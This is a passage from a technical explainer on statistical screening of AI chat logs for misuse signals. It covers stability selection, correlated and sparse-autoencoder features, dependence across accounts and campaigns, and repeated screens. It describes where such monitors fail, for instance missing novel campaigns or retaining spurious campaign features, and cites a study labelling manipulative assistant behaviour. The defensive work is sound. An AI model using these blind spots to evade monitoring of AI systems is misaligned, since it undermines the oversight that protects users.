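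Clusters of different sizes bring back the problem of unequal selection probabilities. If a cluster contains 20 uninformative keywords, and the lasso picks each on 2% of half-samples and never two together, the cluster's selection frequency is 0.4, compared with 0.02 for a single uninformative keyword. The cluster would still fall below a threshold of 0.9, but its selection probability is no longer low, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

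The team also has to choose the clusters. Faletto and Bien used hierarchical clustering on plant-genome data, with one minus the absolute correlation as the distance between two genetic markers. A loose cutoff could merge two kinds of misuse into one cluster, and a strict one would leave near-duplicates in separate clusters. The theorem assumes that the clusters don't depend on the data being screened, so it would be safest to build them from earlier, unlabelled traffic, which a log-screening team has plenty of.

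Clustering does little to remove false signals that the screen selects consistently. A false signal that overlaps moderately with several real ones will usually form its own cluster, and the screen will keep that cluster as readily as it kept the signal.

### Subspace-based stability

Some overlaps don't fit into clusters. Suppose a log records failed calls for each of four tools, along with the total. The four counts together determine the total exactly. But if they are independent and have equal variance, the total has a correlation of only 0.5 with each, so a strict cutoff puts all five in separate clusters.

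*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) handles correlated signals by replacing the yes-or-no vote on each candidate with its degree of overlap with the signals picked. A candidate's score on a half-sample is the share of its variance that the best weighted sum of the signals picked there reproduces. The score is 1 if the selector picked the candidate itself, and close to 1 if it picked a near-duplicate. The candidate's stability is its average score over all the half-samples.

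If the ten malware classifiers have pairwise correlations of 0.95 and the lasso picks one per half-sample, each classifier has a score of 1 on the tenth of half-samples where it is picked and at least 0.95² = 0.9025 on the rest. Its stability is therefore at least 0.91, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. With correlations of 0.9, a single selected near-duplicate would give it a score of only 0.81, and its stability would be about 0.83, below the threshold.

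The method also scores sets of signals, using the stability of the least stable weighted sum of their members. Two of the malware classifiers together get a low score because the selector rarely captures the difference between them, which is one such sum. The method therefore outputs alternative lists, each with one malware classifier, and the team can choose the cheapest to run.

The advantage over simpler methods depends on the base selector. Zhang, Bien and Taeb simulated 200 signals, 17 of them real. Some of the correlations came from clusters of signals and others from signals that were sums of others. They tried the lasso and best-subset regression, which looks for the best-fitting model with at most a set number of signals. The table gives their averages at each method's best setting. True and false positives can be fractional because the study also measured them by overlap.

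| | Lasso: false | Lasso: true | Best subset: false | Best subset: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base selector alone | 4.52 | 12.80 | 0.77 | 12.10 |
| Stability selection | 1.07 | 12.24 | 0.02 | 9.90 |
| Cluster stability selection | 0.91 | 12.22 | 0.14 | 11.01 |
| Subspace stability | 0.90 | 12.30 | 0.08 | 11.51 |

With best-subset regression, plain stability selection missed more than two real signals because of vote splitting, and the subspace method recovered most of them. With the lasso, the three stability methods performed almost equally. On this evidence, a team that already uses the lasso has little reason to adopt the most complicated of the three.

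The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of candidates. The published algorithm can search these sets along random paths or along a single greedy path, which returns only one list. Its error bound is weak. The bound matches the standard stability selection bound when signals are uncorrelated, but correlation within clusters adds terms before squaring. With 1,000 candidates, 28 picks and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about 17 if near-duplicates have a correlation of 0.999 with their cluster's main signal. At a correlation of 0.95, it is over 500, although the screen can't retain more than 31 signals.

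### Decorrelating the signals

Another approach is to remove the correlations before running the lasso. Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, first rank the signals by how well they predict the outcome. They then go down the ranking and subtract from each signal the part that the higher-ranked signals can predict (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation). The top-ranked malware classifier is unchanged, and each of the other nine keeps only the little it adds. Stability selection then runs on these remainders.

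The selections become more consistent. On the riboflavin data with 71 samples, the agreement index rose to 0.75, after previously settling just above 0.2. Two genes had selection frequencies of 0.945 and 0.805, up from a previous highest of 0.606.

However, the proof that decorrelation restores the irrepresentable condition assumes that every relevant signal ranks above the irrelevant ones correlated with it. If an irrelevant signal ranks higher, decorrelation leaves it unchanged and reduces the relevant signal to the part uncorrelated with it. To test this, Nouraie, Smith and Muller skipped the ranking in a simulation where the relevant signal came last in each group. The selections were again more stable than without decorrelation, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero at every threshold.

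The ranking causes two further problems for a log-screening team. It uses the labels of all the conversations, so a coincidence in the full data can put an uninformative signal near the top before anyone draws a half-sample. The two halves of a pair are then no longer independent, and the error bound no longer holds. Ranking the signals on separate data would avoid this. The method also assumes that no signal is an exact combination of the others, which cannot be true with 4,088 genes and 71 samples. After about 70 genes, subtracting the earlier genes from the next one leaves nothing, so the ranking has probably already determined much of the selection. The running example has more conversations than signals, so the team would only need to drop totals and other exact combinations.

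### Added noise or a ridge penalty

*2D Stability Selection* adds random noise to every value of every signal before each lasso fit, repeats this at several noise levels, and averages the selection frequencies. In the simulation with ten irrelevant variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cut their average selection frequency from 47% to 9%. The weak relevant variables stayed between 54% and 62% up to a noise level of 0.4, but their frequency also fell almost to zero at a level of 3.

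Noise works because it penalises large weights. If the noise has variance ν² and is independent across signals, the expected squared error for a conversation is

(y − Σₖ xₖβₖ)² + ν² Σₖ βₖ².

The added term is the ridge regression penalty. A lasso fit on noisy signals is therefore, on average, an elastic net, a regression with both penalties.

Given that equivalence, one could leave out the noise and use an elastic net as the base selector. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller tried this on simulated datasets in which five of 1,000 variables were relevant. The table gives the results for 400 observations, first with one overlapping irrelevant variable and then with five.

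| Method | Retained an overlapping irrelevant variable | Retained exactly the five relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection with the lasso | 73.0%; 98.5% | 26.5%; 0.5% |
| With added noise | 5.0%; 0.0% | 68.0%; 8.5% |
| With one fixed elastic net | 2.0%; 2.5% | 79.5%; 78.0% |
| With a range of ridge penalties | 2.0%; 3.5% | 78.5%; 48.0% |

The fixed elastic net excluded the irrelevant variables about as well as adding noise did, and it found the right set more often. It also required computing only a fifth as many settings, with equal effort per setting. Repetition still mattered, because in an earlier experiment on the same design, one elastic net fitted to the full data picked the single irrelevant variable in 60% to 67% of datasets. The comparison covers only one design, and its threshold was set at the largest gap between selection frequencies, a rule that the error bound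 doesn't cover. A team that wants the bound to apply should fix the threshold τ in advance.

A ridge penalty can't remove every signal that is stable but wrong. When the relevant signals are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty changes the total in the irrepresentable condition from A to

(A + ν²B/λ) / (1 + ν²),

where B is the irrelevant signal's covariance with the outcome and λ is the lasso penalty, scaled for squared errors divided by 2n. In the simulated design, A was 1.125 but B was −0.1, because the relevant variables that the irrelevant one resembled had effects that nearly cancelled out. With λ = 0.05 and ν² = 0.25, the total falls to 0.5 and the lasso can exclude the variable.

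When the signal has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two real signals, and both real signals have a weight of 1, its covariance with the outcome is 1.2, and the same penalties raise its total from 1.2 to 5.76. The ridge penalty makes the problem worse because it favours signals with a strong overall association with the outcome. The randomised lasso was designed for this case and should do better. This case is probably the more common one in log screening, since different signs of misuse tend to be associated with harm in the same direction, so a signal that overlaps with several of them will usually be associated with harm too.

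The elastic net also tends to select near-duplicates together, which reduces vote splitting. But if all ten malware classifiers pass, they use up the ten investigations the team can do in a week. Grouping them into one cluster first would leave nine for other signals.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Features from a sparse autoencoder are subject to both errors, and they can also change when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared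 in at most 5% of them.

The 10% had some structure. Together they spanned much the same subspace in every run, and that subspace had fewer dimensions than the one the stable features spanned. A synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests why. They built data from 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. There are many ways to lay out 20 directions in a plane, and each run produced a different one. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

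When a team retrains its autoencoder, a retained feature that disappears may therefore still be present as a combination of new ones. The team can test this by predicting the old feature's scores from the new features on the same conversations, much as the subspace method does. The test is needed because the study compared the directions of features, and a screen's scores also depend on which features the autoencoder activates.

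Most of the unstable features seem to be of limited use. They were active less often, tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and had little effect on GPT-2's predictions when removed. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rare kind of misuse might appear in just this sort of unusual string.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was 0.3% in the standard type, which uses a lasso-style penalty, and 9.8% in the type that keeps the 64 largest scores. Training the second type for longer reduced its share only to about 8%. However, the standard type reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the second type.

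Pooling features from several runs as a safeguard can cause vote splitting, in which copies of the same feature divide its selections among them. If a team pools ten autoencoders, a feature that appears in all ten enters the list ten times, and each copy may have a selection frequency of only about 0.1, while a feature found in only one run keeps all its selections. The screen would then favour the least reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their pool, then built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. A team could freeze such an autoencoder and use its features as candidates.

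## What goes wrong when log entries are not independent?

The error bound relies on the two halves of a complementary pair being independent, which fails if both contain parts of the same event. For example, a user who wants malware may send 40 messages in one conversation, start six conversations from one account, and share a prompt template with people who use other accounts.

If the team draws conversations at random, the two halves nearly always share such activity. Two conversations from one account land in different halves about half the time. With five conversations, both halves contain at least one about 94% of the time, and with ten, they do 99.8% of the time.

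### How much log entries resemble one another

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how much user replies within a conversation resemble each other, using two public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model labelled each reply as accepting, checking or challenging the assistant's last answer. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, and about 21% of the variation in this behaviour came from differences between conversations. At that level of resemblance, ten replies from one conversation give about as much information about the overall rate as 3.5 replies from separate conversations.

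Leaving out neighbouring turns would not make the remaining entries independent, because some conversations contain more questioning throughout, so even distant turns resemble each other. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. When Biswas and Lin compared turns only within the same conversation, most of this difference disappeared, with estimates between −2.9 and +7.6 points depending on the method.

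Conversations from one user also resemble each other. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports 221 conversations in which users wrongly assumed that a chatbot could read web pages. These came from 144 internet addresses, and 26 of those addresses supplied 47% of the conversations. The researchers had already removed 76 exact or near duplicates from the whole set they reviewed.

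This clustering changed one of O'Brien and colleagues' results. The older of two model families refused requests more often, 36.0% against 27.2%, with a p-value of 0.049. When the researchers accounted for several conversations coming from the same address, the p-value rose to 0.079, so a screen at the 5% level would no longer flag the difference.

The harmful conversations in the running example are probably more clustered than those in a random sample of traffic, because the team finds them through user reports and existing alerts, and a reviewer who confirms one will often look at the rest of that account. Labeling can also add dependence, for instance when one reviewer with an unusual idea of harm labels a whole batch.

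### What dependence does to the bound

When the halves are dependent, the chance that both select k is no longer π_k², as it is in Shah and Samworth's proof. The extension below is derived here from their argument and is not a published theorem.

Let A be 1 if the selector picks signal k on the first half and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the second half. Their covariance is c_k = E(AB) − E(A)E(B). Both halves have the same selection probability, π_k, so the probability of a double pick is

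E(AB) = π_k² + c_k.

The remaining steps of the proof are unchanged, and adding up over the uninformative signals gives

E(V) ≤ Σₖ (π_k² + c_k) / (2τ − 1).

Suppose q = 28, p = 1,000 and τ = 0.9, and every candidate is uninformative and has the same selection probability, 0.028. If r is the correlation between the two picks, their covariance is r × 0.028 × 0.972. The table shows the effect on the bound.

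| Correlation between picks | Chance of a pick on one half, given a pick on the other | Bound on E(V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 5.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 32.0% | 11.2 |
| 1 (identical picks) | 100% | 35 |

Even a correlation of 0.03 doubles the bound, because an uninformative signal is very rarely picked in both halves when the halves are independent. The bound in the last row is useless, since the screen can't retain more than 31 signals at these settings.

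Writing the same bound in terms of q and p shows why a longer list of candidates no longer helps much:

E(V) ≤ [(1 − r)q²/p + rq] / (2τ − 1).

The q²/p term shrinks as p grows, but the rq term does not. With r = 0.1 and q = 28, the rq term alone adds 3.5 false selections to the bound, however many candidates the team has. To bring the bound below 1 again with 1,000 candidates, the team would have to cut q to 7.

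The size of r depends on how many conversations each account contributes and how similar those conversations are. Suppose the simple selector tests one signal at a time, and two conversations from the same account have a correlation of 0.5 in an uninformative signal and 0.5 in the label. The effect on the test depends on the product of these two correlations, 0.25. If the test statistics are normally distributed and the team still picks 28 signals per half, the bound is about 1.2 with two conversations per account, 2.7 with five and 5.7 with ten.

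Because the two correlations multiply, the signals most at risk are those that barely vary within an account, such as the account's country, its age or the user's language. If a signal varies randomly from one conversation to the next, the product is near zero even when the labels are strongly clustered, so whether the signal is selected on one half is nearly independent of whether it is selected on the other.

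These figures are upper limits, and the actual number of false selections may be much lower. The team could not find c_k by counting double picks, because real signals produce them too.

### A test on conversation data

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026), the closest published study to a log screen, tested how far dependence between turns distorts a search for signs of manipulation. It used 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four commercial chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of a user message and a reply. A language model gave each pair three yes-or-no labels, including one for manipulative behaviour by the assistant. Schessl computed 66 metrics per pair, such as how far the text's embedding had moved since the previous turn, and ran 113 tests, each for a correlation between a metric and a label.

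An ordinary analysis pools all the turns and treats them as independent. In that analysis, 65 of the 113 associations were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common way to control the false discovery rate. Schessl then applied a dependence-aware test, which takes the larger of two p-values.

One of these p-values comes from a smaller effective sample size,

n_eff = n(1 − ρ_xρ_y) / (1 + ρ_xρ_y),

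where ρ_x and ρ_y are the correlations between one turn and the next in the metric and in the label. With 200 turns, ρ_x = 0.8 and ρ_y = 0.33, the effective sample size is about 117. A metric-label correlation of 0.15 then has a p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.034.

The other comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations 2,000 times and counts how often the correlation changes sign. Only 35 of the 65 associations had a p-value below 0.05 on the combined test, and 30 remained after Schessl applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the corrected p-values.

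Without the bootstrap, all 65 would have passed on the effective sample size alone. The effective sample size formula accounts only for persistence from one turn to the next, while the bootstrap also accounts for lasting differences between conversations. For example, one running total had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across 11,395 turns. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages, the correlation fell to 0.024.

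The stricter test also misses more real effects, so an association that fails it may still be real. To measure false alarms separately, Schessl simulated metrics and labels with no association between them. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level.

| Simulated data with no real association | Pooled test | Dependence-aware test |
|---|---|---|
| Metric or label independent from turn to turn | 4.7% to 5.7% | 4.2% to 5.4% |
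| Both persistent, label correlation 0.35 | up to 20.1% | up to 5.6% |
| Both persistent, most extreme setting | 70.6% | 5.9% |

In a screen of 1,000 uninformative candidates, a rate of 20.1% would mean about 200 false selections instead of 50, and a rate of 70.6% would mean about 700. The extreme setting had correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 between neighbouring turns, well above the 0.35 typical of the manipulation label in the real conversations. Even with the false discovery rate controlled, the pooled test still produced false discoveries. In simulations of 113 tests with no real associations, it produced at least one in 28.3% of studies with a label correlation of 0.35 and in 73.2% with a correlation of 0.6.

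Schessl also checked whether findings from 152 of the conversations replicated in the rest. The main hold-out set had 36 unseen conversations, and a larger set added 14 that Schessl had already processed in a pilot. Pooled testing found 56 associations in the 152 conversations, and 35 of these also passed the dependence-aware test. An association counted as replicated if it was significant again in the same direction.

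| Result in the first 152 conversations | Replicated in 36 unseen conversations | Replicated in all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the dependence-aware test (35) | 10 (28.6%) | 13 (37.1%) |
| Passed only the pooled test (21) | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |

The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on small counts of related tests, and Schessl gives no significance level. The rate is low in both groups partly because few conversations were left for the second test.

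The more serious weakness is that one of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs and 78.5% of the pairs in the unseen set, so the replication mainly shows that patterns carried over to new conversations with the same person. When Schessl left this user out, 27 of the 40 associations found by pooled testing failed the stricter test. Eight of the 35 associations that had survived in the full data changed sign when Schessl left out one of the users. Schessl also chose how to treat missing values after seeing initial results, and keeping the original values would have lowered the share of failures from 46.2% to 36.1%.

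The two analyses nearly agreed on three public collections of conversations between people, where 52 of 53 associations survived. The labels in those collections, such as whether an utterance was a question, had little or no tendency to persist from one turn to the next. A harmful-use label in a log probably persists more, since someone trying to obtain malware tends to keep trying for many turns. On a fourth collection, of counselling recordings, Schessl compared confidence intervals from resampling single utterances with those from resampling whole recordings. Resampling whole recordings typically made the intervals 1.7 times as wide, and five of the 22 intervals that had excluded zero now included it.

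Resampling whole conversations can't remove a bias that every conversation shares. One of the 30 final discoveries involved a metric that Schessl computed over a moving window of turns. The metric nearly always rose while the window was filling, when manipulation labels were also less common. Its correlation with the label was −0.127 overall but 0.008 once the window was full. A team screening such metrics should leave out the turns before the window fills.

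### Drawing whole accounts

The running example avoids the problem with turns because each row is a conversation. But conversations from the same account are not independent either. To keep each account's conversations in the same half-sample, the team splits the accounts at random into two halves and runs the lasso on all the conversations in each half.

The theorem allows this because Shah and Samworth, like Meinshausen and Bühlmann, assume independent draws, and each draw can be a collection of measurements. One draw can therefore be an account with all its conversations, however many there are. If accounts are independent, c_k is zero and the original bound applies.

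Having fewer sampling units doesn't weaken the bound, which doesn't depend on n, but it does lead to more missed signals. Suppose the 200 harmful conversations come from 40 accounts with five each. A half-sample then contains only 20 harmful accounts, and a signal has to be consistent across accounts for the lasso to keep picking it. With a product of correlations of 0.25, as before, the 200 conversations carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Drawing whole accounts keeps that information and stops the team from treating repeated evidence as new. The team should still stratify, now by whether an account has a harmful conversation.

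A simpler alternative is to keep one random conversation per account and draw half-samples as usual. This works well for harmless traffic, which is plentiful. For harmful conversations, it would cut the sample from 200 to 40, too few for most teams.

Accounts are the wrong unit if one person runs several of them, or if many people paste the same template. The team then has to group accounts into campaigns, using whatever links it can find. O'Brien and colleagues treated conversations as near duplicates if they came from the same internet address and their first real messages shared at least 80% of their distinct words. They note that one person may use several addresses and several people may share one. A single campaign can also send prompts from many addresses, so the team should compare texts across addresses.

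When the team is unsure whether two accounts belong to the same campaign, it is safer to merge them. If the team merges two unrelated accounts, it loses a sampling unit but the bound still holds. If it fails to merge two accounts from one campaign, the halves are dependent again and the bound may fail.

But merging must leave enough units for the method to split. In Schessl's data, treating users as the sampling units would leave only four, and four users can be split in half in only three ways. Drawing 50 complementary pairs would repeat those three splits.

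### When one campaign dominates

Suppose that 120 of the 200 harmful conversations come from one campaign whose template opens with "Dear colleague" and asks for answers in numbered steps. Neither feature is related to harm in general. If the team draws conversations at random, every half-sample contains about 60 of the campaign's conversations. The lasso will probably pick "Dear colleague" nearly every time, giving it a selection frequency close to 1. The screen will then retain it at any threshold, even though all the evidence for it comes from one campaign.

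If the team draws whole campaigns, each campaign falls into exactly one half of each complementary pair. A feature that the lasso selects only when a particular campaign is present therefore has a selection frequency of 0.5, whether that campaign has 120 conversations or 12,000. More generally, if c independent campaigns share a feature and the lasso selects it exactly when at least one is in the half-sample, its selection frequency is about 1 − (1/2)^c.

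| Independent campaigns with the feature | Selection frequency | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Drop | Drop |
| 2 | 0.75 | Keep | Drop |
| 3 | 0.88 | Keep | Drop |
| 4 | 0.94 | Keep | Keep |

A threshold of 0.9 thus requires a feature of this kind to appear in at least four separate campaigns. The r-concave bound can allow thresholds below one half, such as the 0.43 in the earlier example. At such a threshold, a feature that appears in only one campaign would pass even when whole campaigns are the units.

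A large campaign can also keep real signals from being selected. In the half-samples that contain it, the campaign's incidental features take up some of the 28 places. If the lasso picks a real signal on 95% of the half-samples without the campaign but only 60% of those with it, the signal's frequency is about 0.78, which is too low for τ = 0.9. The team can reduce this effect by keeping, say, at most five randomly chosen conversations per campaign. The units remain independent because the team trims each campaign separately.

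Requiring a signal to appear in several campaigns is the right way to find signals that will work on future misuse, but the screen will then miss a new campaign whose signals appear nowhere else, however dangerous it is. The team needs a separate tool for those, such as a search for near-duplicate prompts. "Dear colleague" would make a poor general monitor, but it may work very well for finding the rest of this campaign.

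### Dependence over time

Grouping by account doesn't remove dependence that comes from timing. A news story can prompt thousands of unrelated users to ask similar questions in the same week, and a model update can change the replies to everyone at once. Bijral (2019), in *On Selecting Stable Predictors in Time Series Models*, adapts stability selection to such data by drawing blocks of time. The method works as follows:

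1. Cut the series into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
2. Set aside every second block, so that a gap separates the blocks that remain.
3. Randomly divide the remaining blocks into two halves, run the base selector on each, and repeat.

The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent if the series is mixing, which means that dependence between events fades as the time between them grows. Bijral measures what is left with a coefficient β_a, which is zero if events separated by a gap of length a are fully independent. If μ blocks remain after step 2, then

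P(the screen retains k) ≤ Cπ_k² + (μ − 1)β_a,

where C is the factor from the unimodal bound, about 0.43 for τ = 0.9 and 50 pairs. The added term is the price of the remaining dependence.

The added term applies to every candidate. A year of logs cut into weekly blocks leaves 26 blocks after step 2, so with 1,000 uninformative candidates the added terms total 25,000 × β_a. To keep that total below one false selection, β_a would have to be under 0.00004, and a team has no practical way to check that.

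Bijral avoids the calculation by assuming blocks long enough that the added term never exceeds the first term. The bound is then twice the unimodal one, or about 0.68 for the running example. But this result also requires every candidate's selection probability to be at least the share of candidates that are real signals. If 10 of the 1,000 candidates are real, the selector must pick every uninformative signal at least 1% of the time, which it won't do for a keyword that hardly anyone types.

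The method also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. This assumption often fails for logs because users change, developers replace models and attackers adapt. A campaign that runs for months will also appear in many blocks, so a one-week gap between blocks won't make them independent.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the blocks are necessary. On four datasets of air quality and indoor temperature, with blocks of one to three days, regressions on the selected variables usually predicted better than the lasso and similar methods. But Bijral didn't compare the method with ordinary stability selection, so the improvement may have come from the repeated draws rather than the blocks.

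For a single week of logs, splitting by account or campaign is more useful than splitting by time block, because a week contains too few blocks. If the model changed during that week, the team can add the model version to the lasso as an unpenalised variable, so that the lasso doesn't select a signal merely because it differs between the two versions.

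## What happens to the guarantee when the screen is repeated?

The bound on E(V) covers one screen, with data, candidates and settings that the team fixed in advance. The team in the running example screens its logs every week, and the expected numbers of false selections add up whether or not the screens are independent. At q = 28 and τ = 0.9, the weekly limit of 0.98 expected false selections becomes a yearly limit of 52 × 0.98, or about 51. This total counts repeats, so 51 false selections could be 51 different uninformative signals or the same one retained in 51 weeks.

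### The cost of a yearly limit

Whether 51 is too many depends on what the team does with retained signals. If it investigates each one and discards the false alarms, it wastes about one investigation a week, which is the rate it agreed to. If it turns every retained signal into a permanent monitor, the errors accumulate. Fifty-one uninformative monitors that each flag a random 1% of conversations would together flag about 40% of them.

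To keep expected false alarms below one a year with the same bound, the team has to cut q to 3. The limit is then 3² / 800 = 0.011 a week, or 0.59 a year, whereas q = 4 would give 1.04 a year. With q = 3, at most three signals can reach the threshold. If the log contains ten equally strong real signals, each has an average selection frequency of at most 0.3, and the screen will probably retain none of them.

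There are less costly ways to get a similar limit.

| Schedule, with τ = 0.9 | q | Limit on false selections per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 28 | 51 |
| Weekly | 3 | 0.59 |
| Weekly, with the unimodal bound | 6 | 0.81 |
| Quarterly | 14 | 0.98 |
| Weekly, keeping only signals that pass two weeks running | 28 | 0.05 |

A quarterly screen also has thirteen times as much data as a weekly one, but misuse that starts in January may go unnoticed until the end of March. The last row assumes that different weeks' data are independent and that the assumptions of the original theorem hold. The probability that an uninformative signal passes is then at most 0.00098 for one screen and about one in a million for two given screens. A year has 51 pairs of successive weeks, so the expected number of false alarms in a year is at most 51 × 1,000 × 0.00098², or about 0.05. A real signal that passes in 80%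 of weeks passes both screens of a given pair 64% of the time, so this rule loses far fewer real signals than q = 3 does. The rule gives no protection against an uninformative signal that overlaps with several real ones, because the lasso picks such a signal every week.

### Overlapping data and false confirmation

Passing a second screen is evidence only if the second screen uses new data. Because harmful conversations are rare, a team may prefer to screen a rolling window, such as the last four weeks of logs every week. Successive screens then share three-quarters of their conversations, so a coincidence in the shared data can appear in both.

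The one-at-a-time selector from earlier shows how large the effect is. At τ = 0.9, it retains a signal when the difference between harmful and harmless conversations is at least 4.05 standard errors. The correlation between the differences in two windows of equal size is the fraction of data the windows share. The table gives the chance that an uninformative signal passes again after passing once by luck.

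| Windows | Shared data | Chance of passing the next screen too |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weeks | None | 0.005% |
| Two weeks, screened weekly | 1/2 | 1.4% |
| Four weeks, screened weekly | 3/4 | 11% |
| 28 days, screened daily | 27/28 | 56% |

With the four-week window, a false selection is about 2,000 times as likely to recur the next week as it would be on new data. The overlap between consecutive windows does not change the expected number of false selections in a year of weekly screens, but it concentrates them in fewer signals that each recur several times. If a team trusts signals more when they recur, some of these false signals will be among those it trusts most.

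A campaign that runs for two weeks can contribute to both screens even when they cover separate dates. For a fair second test, the team should leave out accounts and campaigns that appeared in the first screen.

Existing monitors can also make a signal look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 of next week's 200 harmful conversations reach the reviewers through alerts on one signal. Those 20 were found because the signal was high, so at least 10% of the harmful class will have a high value, compared with perhaps 1% of ordinary traffic. When the team screens that signal again, it should leave out the conversations that the signal's monitor found.

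### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose a team runs a screen 12 times in one week, once for each combination of three definitions of "harmful" and four ways of preparing the scores, and reports the run with the longest list. Suppose also that each run has a 10% chance of making ten false selections and otherwise makes none, so that it averages one. If the runs are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one makes false selections, and the longest list will then usually come from one of those runs. The reported list therefore contains about seven false selections on average.

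The sum of the limits still covers this case. The reported run cannot contain more false selections than all 12 runs together, so its expected number is at most 12 × 0.98, or about 12. This holds only if the team chose the 12 runs before seeing any results. If it designs a thirteenth run after looking at the first 12, that run has no valid limit of its own, because its settings depend on coincidences in the same data. The team would have to add up the limits for every run it might have designed, and nobody can list those.

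Trying several thresholds weakens the guarantee less, because every signal that passes at a high threshold also passes at a lower one. If the team considers 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 with q = 28, the limit of 3.9 for 0.6 covers all three. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) proposes choosing τ from the data and mentions 0.5 as a possible floor. At 0.5 the worst-case formula divides by zero and gives no limit, so a team using this approach needs a higher floor or one of the bounds that work at lower thresholds.

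Choices like these can greatly change a result. Ramdas analysed measurements of 7,129 gene probes from 38 leukaemia patients in 120 ways, varying the correction for background noise, the test statistic and the patients included. All 120 analyses used a target false discovery rate of 10%, but the number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951. Only 66 probes were among the discoveries in every analysis.

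The team can require agreement across all its planned runs instead of choosing one. If all 12 runs use the same label, keeping only the signals that every run retained leaves the limit at 0.98. Keeping those that at least half of the runs retained doubles the limit to 1.96, because each false signal kept under this rule adds at least one half to the average number of false selections per run. Agreement was also informative in the leukaemia data, where Ramdas scored each probe between 0 and 1 by how consistently the 120 analyses selected it. Data from 34 other patients supported 51.3% of the probes with scores above 0.75, compared with 5.5% of those with positive scores up to 0.25.

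Ramdas's scores weight each analysis's selections in inverse proportion to the length of its list, since long lists would dominate simple selection frequencies. In one of his examples, there are ten real signals and 90 uninformative ones that always move together. Each analysis has a one in ten chance of selecting all 100 signals and otherwise selects only the ten real ones, so its false discovery rate is 9%. If 12 of 120 analyses select everything, each uninformative signal has a selection frequency of 0.1, and together the 90 make up almost half of the total. With Ramdas's weighting, their share is 9%. In general, the uninformative signals' weighted share averages no more than the false discovery rate of the individual analyses. That result also requires the analyst to choose the set of analyses in advance.

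### New candidates from old logs

An analyst who reads 100 harmful conversations may notice that many mention a deadline, write a keyword list for deadlines and add it to the candidates. If the next screen uses the same conversations, the new candidate is almost certain to do well, because it was created to match them. Counting it as candidate number 1,001 does not correct for this. The analyst would have added a different candidate after noticing a different coincidence, and p would have to include every candidate that could have been added this way.

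Setting data aside protects against this only the first time the data is used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 observations of 10,000 random attributes with random labels, and split them into equal training and holdout sets. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The score was too high because they had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

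Their remedy is a reusable holdout, in which software guards the holdout set and releases very little about it. The algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst proposes a measure with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a rule classifies a conversation correctly, and calculates its average on the training set.
2. The software compares this with the average on the holdout set, and adds random noise to the comparison.
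3. If the two are close, the software returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the averages agree.
4. If they are not, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

In the same experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true values. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst could still build a good classifier. In theory, the number of measures can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed comparisons grows more slowly than the square of that size.

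The constants make this guarantee impractical for log screening. To check 1,000 measures to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, a team would need about 1.7 million independent holdout conversations for the theorem to apply. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less cautious ones in their experiment. A team could do the same, but it would have to rely on simulations instead of the theorem.

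A simpler version, SparseValidate, suits small teams better. The analyst may ask only yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, and the software stops after a fixed number of yeses. This cap limits the number of possible answer histories, and therefore how far the answers can lead the analyst towards a coincidence. With 20 questions and a maximum of two yeses, the theorem allows for 211 histories. If the analyst asks each time whether a signal's p-value on the holdout set is below 0.0001, the chance that any given question produces a false yes is at most 211 × 0.0001, or about 2%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar approach, in which scientists develop hypotheses on exploration data using any methods they like and use a protected holdout set only to confirm them before publication.

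### Spending and earning an error budget

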